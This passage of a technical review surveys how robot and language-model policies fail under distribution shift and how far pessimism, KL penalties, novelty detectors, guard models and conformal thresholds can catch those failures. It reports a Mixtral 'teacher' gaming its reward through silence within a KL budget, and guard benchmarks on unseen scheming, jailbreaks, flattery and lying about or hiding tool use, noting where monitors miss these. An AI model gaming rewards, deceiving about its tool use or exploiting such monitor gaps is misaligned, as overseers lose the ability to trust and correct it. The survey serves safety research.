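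Xiaomi's researchers see no sign that the gains from more data are levelling off. But between 2,500 and 20,000 hours of data, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, or about a fifth with each doubling. At that rate, reducing failures to 1% would take around 15 more doublings, or some 33,000 times as much data. This is a crude extrapolation from four tasks, and better models or better-chosen data could speed up progress. Even so, it suggests that a policy can improve steadily for years and still fail often enough to need other protection.

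### What happens when testers change the scene

Most developers of vision-language-action models report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places, so a policy can score well by memorising movements. Several groups have built harder versions to find out how much of the success comes from memorisation.

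*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. On the original tasks, π0 and π0.5 succeeded more than 90% of the time and OpenVLA about three-quarters. Changes in appearance, wording and surroundings had mixed effects, but success fell to nearly zero when the objects moved or the task changed slightly. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks after the objects moved.

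The policies' failures are more revealing than their scores. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

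In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The results for three of the models show how unevenly the changes hurt performance.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
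| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope well with new wording largely because it ignored the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success rate hardly changed in one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the policy tended to carry out the original task.

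Ordinary imitation learning can easily produce a policy that ignores its instructions. If the demonstrators always did the same thing in a given scene, the policy can predict their actions from the image alone, so ignoring the instruction doesn't hurt its performance in training. Demonstrations of several different tasks in each scene would help, but more data of the same kind would not.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared ACT, a small policy trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations, with π0.5, which had broad training before it learned the same tasks. The benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 kinds of change. Changes in appearance reduced ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points on average, but π0.5's by only 8 to 10. This supports the argument for broad training, though ACT did better than π0.5 when nothing changed.

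Language had the opposite effect. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered ACT's success rate by less than one point, but lowered π0.5's by 19 points with one arm and 24 with two. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. It kept succeeding at the original task even when the instruction described a different one, which is a fault in a robot meant to follow instructions. π0.5 uses the instruction but depends too much on its exact wording. The team also tested ACT on a real robot with five tasks. The simulation predicted absolute success rates only roughly, but it predicted the relative effect of each change to within about 12 points on average.

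In the largest of these tests, *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, including blurred images, wrong joint readings, delayed commands and additional objects. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most on average. Some weaknesses were specific to one or two models. When the testers added one irrelevant clause to the correct instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.5% of runs and another model, AVA-VLA, in 1.5%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 69%. A policy may therefore make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when the wording changes.

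*LIBERO-MOR* probably overstates the overall drop in success somewhat. π0.5 scored 97% in undisturbed runs but no more than 76% at the mildest setting of any disturbance, even light image compression. It also did better with five additional objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%). This suggests that something other than the disturbances lowered the scores in the disturbed runs. Comparisons between different strengths of the same disturbance are more reliable. Under motion blur, π0.5's success rate fell from 65% at the mildest setting to 34.5% and then 0.5% as the blur increased.

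Supporters of broad training can fairly reply that these benchmarks mostly test policies after training on a narrow set of demonstrations, which may have undone some of the benefit of the earlier, broader training. Newer and larger models also do better. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached a robot controller to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. The resulting policy succeeded in 45.1% of runs in part of LIBERO-PRO, compared with at most 31.3% for versions built on smaller models. It scored above 96% on the corresponding undisturbed tasks, so the disturbances still cut its success rate by more than half. The test covered only changes in appearance and surroundings, and left out the changes in position and task that had brought earlier models' success rates close to zero.

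Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that went against its training data. In that data, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when every demonstration went the other way. For this task, π0.7 needed an additional model that generated a picture of the desired result. Ignoring instructions therefore seems to be a fault that better training can greatly reduce, so the 2025 results don't establish a permanent limit of learned policies.

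### Whether training in values carries over

Developers of language models face a similar problem because they can't train a model on every situation where its behaviour will matter. Two findings from Anthropic support different conclusions.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their similarity to the test.

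Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found a method that improved only the test score. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can't assume trained behaviour will carry over to new situations without testing the model in situations quite unlike the training examples. Even then, a good result in one unfamiliar situation is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another.

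### Keeping the policy near its data

The second approach is to leave the gaps in the data and train the policy to stay out of them. It developed mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. The algorithm estimates how well each action would work and picks the one with the highest estimate. This tends to favor actions whose estimates are too high, and the worst overestimates are usually for actions that the record hardly covers.

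The standard remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing the estimates. Suppose the kitchen robot is using old records to learn how to load a wine glass.

| Way of loading | Attempts on record | Estimated success | Margin | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the stem | 400 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Held by the rim | 30 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
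| Dropped in from above | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A pessimistic algorithm holds the glass by the stem, whereas an ordinary one would drop it because its network happened to assign 0.90 to an action nobody had tried.

Let Q(a) be the true value of an action and u(a) its margin. If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, the pessimistic choice â satisfies

Q(â) ≥ Q(a\*) − 2u(a\*),

where a\* is the best action. The loss depends only on how well the record covers the best action, however badly the algorithm misjudges the others. Without pessimism, the possible loss is u(a\*) + u(â), and u(â) could be as large as the 0.90 for the dropped glass. Pessimism therefore works well when the record includes good behaviour. If nobody ever loaded a glass properly, the robot can't discover how. The margins usually come from learned models too, so they can be too small in the same way as the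 ensemble's disagreement about the mug's reflection.

A robot can also take a familiar action that later leads to an unfamiliar situation. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes a remedy called the Lyapunov density model. Like the reachability calculations behind safety filters, it accounts for where actions lead, but it measures closeness to the training data instead of distance from an obstacle.

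Let P(s, a) be how densely the training data cover action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. The calculation starts with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a), which is high for rare situations, and repeatedly applies the update

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

until nothing changes. The final value shows how far from its data the policy will have to go at some point, even if it chooses as well as possible from then on.

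For example, suppose the kitchen robot can carry a glass along the counter or across the open dishwasher door. The data density is 0.1 all along the counter. It starts at 0.2 on the door, but crossing the door forces the arm into a posture where the density is 0.01 whatever the arm does next. If the engineers set a minimum density of 0.05, a one-step check allows both routes. The Lyapunov density model rules out the door because its value, −ln 0.01 = 4.6, is above the limit of −ln 0.05 = 3.0. It allows the counter, whose value is −ln 0.1 = 2.3.

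With perfect knowledge of the data density and the robot's dynamics, a policy that starts within the limit can stay within it indefinitely. In practice both come from learned models, which can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and the guarantee weakens as their errors grow. In simulations that included a hopping robot and the control of blood glucose, the method did better than one-step density checks and ensembles. The results depended heavily on the choice of limit. The hopping robot exploited errors in its model and fell over when the limit was too loose, and it stood still when the limit was too strict.

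Latent Policy Barrier, which Zhanyi Sun and Shuran Song introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to robots that see through cameras. One model learns only to imitate expert demonstrations. A second model learns to predict how each action will change the robot's latent state, its compressed description of the scene. This second model can also learn from the robot's own attempts, because a failed grasp shows what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place. As the robot works, the system predicts where the planned actions will lead and adjusts them to bring the latent state back towards those in the demonstrations. It can therefore correct small drifts without the human corrections that DAgger requires. It helps much less in a new home, where even the correct actions may lead to latent states far from any demonstration.

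### The KL penalty

Language-model developers use a version of the same idea. They first train a base policy to predict human text, then train it further with rewards, and penalise the new policy for moving too far from the base. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the new policy takes action a and β(a) is the probability under the base policy. The penalty is severe when the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never does. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, any policy with a finite divergence must do so too.

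Limiting the new policy's total divergence from the base policy limits its behaviour, but may allow more than it seems to. Suppose the base policy would do something terrible once in a billion runs. With a limit of 1 nat (the unit when the logarithm is natural), the new policy could do it in about 6% of runs. With a limit of 10 nats, it could do it in about half of them.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. Developers would like to keep the policy close to a person they trust, but they only have a model that imitates that person. A good imitator has to be unsure what the person would do after something unprecedented, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do. A policy that seeks reward can choose those things. Limiting the policy's KL divergence from the imitator doesn't prevent this, because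 the person and the policy can both be close to the imitator while the divergence between them is infinite.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian imitator, written ξ, which considers every computable explanation of the person's past actions and gives shorter programs more weight. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Their theorem says that there is a constant d with the following property. Take any reward function U, and any event E that has never happened before and now happens. For any value v below the highest expected reward that the imitator's own predictions allow, some policy π achieves more than v with

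KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2,

where h is the history so far and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to it. The divergence covers everything the policy does from then on.

The proof starts with any program that predicts the person well and adds a few lines: "If E has happened, pursue the reward; otherwise, carry on as before." Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The altered program is only penalised for its extra length. If the added lines take 100 bits, the imitator must give it at least 2^(−100) times the weight of the original. Once E happens, a policy can follow the altered program with a total divergence from the imitator of about 100 bits, whether it takes ten actions or a million. Over a million actions, that averages 0.0001 bits each, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers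 to watch the total divergence instead of the average per word.

More training data hardly helps. Dataset size doesn't appear in the bound and affects it only indirectly: a larger dataset contains more of the simple events, so an unprecedented event has to be more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to driverless cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

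The theorem assumes an imitator that would need unlimited computing power, and real language models only loosely resemble it. The term K(v·ξ(h)) is hard to interpret. It can be large if no simple pattern describes how well the imitator predicted the past, although choosing v carefully can make it smaller. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, but doesn't show that training will find it. To conclude that such a policy is dangerous, one also has to assume that the reward differs from what people want, that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward, and that the system can work this out.

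Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by the unmodified model, replied in a positive tone. The base policy was also Mixtral. They built the KL limit into the policy's design and allowed a total of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

The teacher learned to say nothing, because its silence made empty replies from the student likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget early on to establish this pattern, and continuing it used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, it also changed the line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89%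 at 20.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour the base policy would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can, within a small budget, push an imitator into simple behaviour that its human examples rarely or never show. It doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour is simple for the reason the theorem gives. The harm was also very mild, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models.

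Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to the main alternative, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, a policy could cause a disaster in 1% of runs even if the trusted person would never cause one. They prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person. The limit was supposed to prevent the policy from maximising the reward. If the limit is on KL divergence instead, and the base policy is a perfect copy, the policy can never do anything the person would never do.

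Cohen and colleagues conclude that the imitator needs to change. Their proposed imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the imitator asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. If the true explanation is in the set, which the designers can make very likely, a system that stays close to this cautious imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. The need for help declines over time, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues on asking a mentor. However, nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible.

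### What an inspector could check

A developer who trains a policy on broad data can give an inspector a list of the training homes, show how success changes with the lighting or the camera position, and report a 75% success rate in rooms the policy had never seen. The success rates are useful for deciding whether to buy the robot, but they are averages, and neither they nor the broad training sets a limit on what the robot does. In the π0.5 experiments, simple controllers carried out the policy's commands without collision detection, so nothing in the software except the policy itself kept the arm from hitting something.

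Methods that keep a policy near its data provide an explicit limit, such as a minimum data density of 0.05 or a total divergence of 10 nats. A program can calculate the value during operation and record any violation. But like a monitor's alarm threshold, the limit restricts how unusual the behaviour is, not how much harm it does. Unusual behaviour and harm are only weakly related if the demonstrators sometimes broke glasses, or if a new kitchen makes even careful movements look unusual.

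A KL limit completely forbids only the actions to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every possible word at least a tiny probability. Engineers can set a probability to zero by hand, but then they have to list the forbidden actions, as they would for a safety filter.

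## Whether a monitor can recognise what it has never seen

Runtime monitors are meant to catch hazards that nobody listed. This works only if a monitor trained on familiar situations can recognise unfamiliar ones and if the unfamiliar situations are the ones where the policy does harm, and researchers dispute both assumptions.

### What the theorems rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when familiar data alone are enough to train a detector. In the simplest version of their setting, the learner receives n examples from the familiar distribution. In operation, a fraction α of situations come from some other distribution that the learner has never sampled. A monitor h labels each situation familiar or unfamiliar, and its risk, or overall error rate, is

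R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h),

where R_in is the share of familiar situations that set off a false alarm and R_out is the share of unfamiliar situations that the monitor misses. Detection is learnable if some training algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest risk that any available monitor could achieve, and if the same number of examples is enough for every pair of distributions under consideration.

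Fang and colleagues prove that when α is unknown, detection can be learnable only if, for every α,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α)·min R_in(h) + α·min R_out(h),

where each minimum ranges over all available monitors. The right-hand side allows one monitor to avoid false alarms and a different one to catch unfamiliar situations. The left-hand side requires a single monitor to do both jobs equally well.

This condition fails when the same observation can come from either distribution. Suppose half the kitchen robot's training images show a mug and half show a drinking glass, and every unfamiliar situation involves a glass with a crack too fine for the camera to detect. The monitor can safely ignore images of mugs, but it must either flag or ignore images of glasses without being able to detect the crack.

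| Response to a glass | Errors if 10% of situations involve a cracked glass | Errors if 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 10% | 60% |
| Always raise an alarm | 45% | 20% |

The training images are the same in both cases, so the learner can't determine which response is better. If it raises an alarm at a glass with probability p, its error rate is 35p percentage points higher than necessary in the first case and 40(1 − p) points higher in the second. Whatever p is, one of these is at least about 18.7 points, and more training images wouldn't help. Fang and colleagues prove that if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is unlearnable for any set of monitors in which at least two disagree about when to raise an alarm.

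A sensor that could detect the sound of the crack would remove the overlap in this example, but removing overlap isn't enough in general. Suppose the training data are dial readings spread between 0 and 1. In one case, every position in that range is safe, so the monitor should accept the gaps between readings. In the other, only a huge number of exact positions are safe, and the dangerous position lies between two of them. However many readings the learner collects before it starts accepting the gaps, a fine enough set of safe positions would have produced readings that looked the same.

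In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that if all we know about the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar situations is that they never overlap, no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α), where α is the share of situations that are unfamiliar. If 10% of situations are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

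### What assumptions buy back

Garov and Chaudhuri consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, given how well detectors do on many benchmarks. They point out that Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case. Non-uniform learnability only requires that the algorithm eventually stop with a good monitor, after however many examples that case needs. Under this weaker standard, several natural assumptions make detection possible.

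| What the designer knows | Enough data eventually suffice | One sample size suffices for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| The distributions don't overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
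| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When a known distance τ separates the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, the learner draws a ball of radius τ around every training example and treats everything outside the balls as unfamiliar. It never misses an unfamiliar situation, because none lies within τ of a familiar one, and false alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region.

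Filling the region can take a lot of data. Suppose the familiar situations fill a square with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. About 200 cells with a diagonal of 0.1 cover the square, so one example per cell is enough. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives (√10/0.1)¹⁰ = 10¹⁵ cells. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space, which reduces the number. The gap is a harder problem, because an engineer can write down a value for τ but can't measure the distance to things nobody has encountered.

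*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how to learn a category from positive examples alone, as a monitor does when it learns what is "familiar". It gives the exact condition under which this is possible when the monitor must come from a given set of candidate rules. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning but not for this. For any tolerance η, there must also be a list of candidate rules that all fit the examples, with at most a fraction η of the list accepting any given situation the examples leave open. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the examples.

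Rules of the form "between a and b" meet this condition. After readings from 18 to 24 degrees, the rule "between 18 and 24" accepts nothing that the readings leave open. Rules of the form "anything except x" are about as simple as rules can be, with a VC dimension of 1, but they fail the condition. However long a list of them is, every rule on it accepts some of the same open situations. People most want monitors to apply a similar rule, letting the robot continue unless it meets the one hazard nobody mentioned.

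### Detectors that measure something else

Under the theorems, detectors can work when familiar and unfamiliar data differ in a suitable way, but only experiments can show whether the data differ in the quantity a detector measures. In an early test, generative models, which can estimate how probable an image is, gave unfamiliar images higher values than familiar ones, the opposite of what researchers had expected. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed an average of 3.464 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so over the 3,072 values in an image, the model favoured the house numbers by about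 3,300 bits. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model.

An image can have high likelihood and still be atypical. If an image's 3,072 values were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most likely image would have every value at zero, but nearly all samples would lie about 55 units from that point. A detector that flags only low likelihood would miss an all-zero image, even though such a sample would be extraordinary.

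Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the criticism to detectors built on classifiers. They trained a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance between features. The AUROC was 0.537. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. The network gave dogs and cats nearly the same features, since its training had never required it to distinguish them.

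A better distance measure would not have solved this. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as such. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on the hardest dataset. Real detectors did worse because they had no advance information about which features would matter. The features that best revealed one unfamiliar dataset often made another harder to detect.

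Their objection to uncertainty is more basic, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is right. It can therefore be high for an ordinary photograph of two objects and low for something quite new. Measuring only epistemic uncertainty, as ensembles try to do, doesn't remove the problem. With unlimited familiar data, the plausible networks narrow to one and this uncertainty disappears, though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with one such method, detection got worse as the training data grew.

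Li and colleagues tested mainly image classifiers, and they acknowledge that broad pre-training usually improves detection. Their results show that a network's uncertainty or feature distances don't always reveal novelty, but don't rule out detectors that work well on particular kinds. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but a robot's supervisor would still need to know whether the robot is about to fail.

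### Strange scenes and failed runs

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured novelty and failure separately. They ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or a reworded instruction. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the layout changed to 77.5% when the camera moved. Of the 1,400 altered runs, 751 (54%) succeeded. A monitor that detected every change and predicted failure each time would have raised a false alarm in all 751.

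The novelty detector reached an AUROC of 0.945, but it had trained on examples of all seven changes. A detector trained only on ordinary scenes reached 0.818. At its chosen threshold, the first detector flagged 1,184 of the altered runs and missed 216. Of the flagged runs, 51% failed, compared with 21% of the missed ones, so novelty was a real but weak sign of failure.

Monitoring the robot during the run gave better evidence of failure. A second model combined the predicted kind of change with the robot's actions and internal features. Its AUROC for failure was 0.69 after 10 actions and 0.85 after 60, in runs of up to 220 actions. Judged by its output at action 60 alone, it flagged 71% of the failures and 12.5% of the successes. But stopping each run at its first warning would, by then, have interrupted 51% of the runs that went on to succeed. The model was also trained on failures under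 the same seven kinds of change, with only the task held out, so these results don't show how it would handle an eighth kind.

Failures in familiar scenes matter just as much. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (June 2026), Mahato and Ren compared runs from the same simulated starting positions with and without a black rectangle over part of the image. The rectangle changed only the policy's visual input, not the objects, the physics or the definition of success.

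| Image | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57 | 43 |
| Partly covered | 17 | 83 |

A monitor that recognised the rectangle every time would catch 83 of the 126 failures and raise 17 false alarms. It would miss the other 43 failures because nothing about those images was unusual, so improving the novelty detector couldn't help catch them.

Mahato and Ren also trained a simple classifier on the policy's internal activations to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, then tested how well it picked out the last 15. Within failed runs with covered images, its AUROC was 0.972, whereas disagreement between the policy's actions on slightly altered images scored 0.496. On failed runs with a shaking camera, which were not in its training data, the classifier scored 0.689. It also issued an average of 3.3 warnings per run with unchanged images, though some of those runs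 may have been heading for failure. The training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions, which makes the high score weaker evidence. Mahato and Ren describe the result as a finding about what the activations contain, and don't claim to have predicted failures in new runs.

### When the policy ignores what matters

Goal misgeneralization is a harder case because the policy keeps acting competently. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but going right earned just as much reward as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

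More varied training can prevent this failure. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also coped with coins elsewhere. These remedies are easy to apply when the designer already suspects that the coin's position matters, but a monitor is supposed to help when the designer doesn't suspect it.

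Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent could ask for help in time. The agent handed control to an expert, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins, whenever its choice of action seemed too uncertain. Over 1,000 levels, all five measures of uncertainty they tried led to more coins than no help. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

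Asking the expert for help at random moments worked better than using any of the five measures of the agent's uncertainty, because the expert was more likely to take over early in the level. A novelty detector applied to the agent's internal features did only about as well as asking at random. Without the random baseline, the improvement over no help would have looked like evidence that the agent's uncertainty was useful.

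Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, using the altered test levels themselves, which a real monitor could not train on. The controller that received the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Even after training on the test levels, it apparently couldn't detect the coin from those features.

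As with the dogs and cats, the likely explanation is that training did not require the agent to represent the coin separately from the end of the level, so a monitor reading its features had little information about the coin. This result comes from one small network in one game. A large model trained on images and text would almost certainly represent a coin, though it might still ignore a strange object when choosing its actions. A monitor with its own view of the scene does not depend on what the agent represents, but it has to work out which of the many unusual things in the scene matter.

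### A test on language models

Developers of language models use guard models, classifiers that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. Testing a guard on unfamiliar failures is difficult because its training data probably include most failures that researchers know about. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the guards on those seven.

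They then added two novelty scores to the guard's own score: the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's internal activations, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a conversation's words are under a model trained on safe conversations. They set each alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would exceed it.

| Unseen failure | Caught by guard alone | Caught with both novelty scores |
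|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 39% with the guard alone to 45% when the Mahalanobis distance was added and 46% with both scores. These averages include familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard alone already caught 91%. Over the seven unseen kinds, average recall rose from 31% with the guard alone to 39% with both scores, a slightly larger gain from a lower starting point.

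A 1.5-billion-parameter guard that used novelty scores did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard because the five guards produced very similar outputs.

The improvement came almost entirely from failures that the guard could already partly recognise. For insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception, the combined monitor still caught fewer than 3% of failures. Broader training didn't reliably help either. When Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the remaining one, the variety clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference to most of the others.

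To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs, the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added. With perplexity added instead, it flagged 10.9%, though recall improved somewhat less. When the researchers included 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data for the Mahalanobis distance, the false alarm rate with that method fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed the same.

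Twenty examples are not many, and Feng and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers can remove such false alarms once they have checked them. But someone has to check each new kind of harmless conversation, and until then the monitor treats it much like an attack. A chatbot provider can review flagged conversations later, whereas a robot that stops in 98% of unusual but harmless kitchens has to wait for a person each time.

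### What would settle the question

An experiment could show that a monitor recognises most of the failures that occur in a particular real use, but not that it recognises every possible novelty, since the theorems rule that out. People who didn't build the monitor would choose the hazards and keep them secret until its thresholds were fixed. They would include strange scenes that are harmless and ordinary scenes in which the policy fails, and count an alarm as a success only if it came early enough to prevent the harm. The monitor would also have to do better than alarms raised at random at the same rate, which the uncertainty measures in CoinRun failed to do.

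The number of kinds of hazard matters more than the number of runs, and MOOD has seven kinds. A monitor that misses a third of all kinds would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Catching all of 59 independently chosen kinds would give 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of kinds chosen in the same way. None of the studies above comes close to testing 59 kinds, and even then the conclusion would depend on future hazards resembling the ones the testers chose.

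It is easier to show that a particular design can't work. Researchers can give a classifier the policy's internal features and the correct answers, as Li and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues did. If a sufficiently flexible classifier still can't separate the runs that end in harm from the others, no monitor that uses only those features can either. Engineers then need another sensor, a different model or a limit that doesn't depend on recognising the hazard.

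## Whether calibrated error rates hold when conditions change

Even a monitor whose score rises before most failures needs a threshold at which the robot stops. Many recent robot monitors set this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to bound the rate of false alarms. The bound relies on new runs resembling the past ones, but monitors are most needed when they don't. Several groups have measured how well the bound holds on new tasks and in altered scenes, and some have tried to repair it.

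### Setting a threshold from past runs

Suppose engineers want the kitchen robot's monitor to raise an alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. They let the robot work until they have 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort the 99 numbers. The threshold is the 95th smallest. In general, for n runs and a target of α, it is the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

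If the next successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. The argument works for any score, however well or badly it predicts failure.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. For about nine sets in ten, the true rate lies between 2% and 9%. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n at a 5% target, so the monitor can guarantee the bound only by never raising an alarm.

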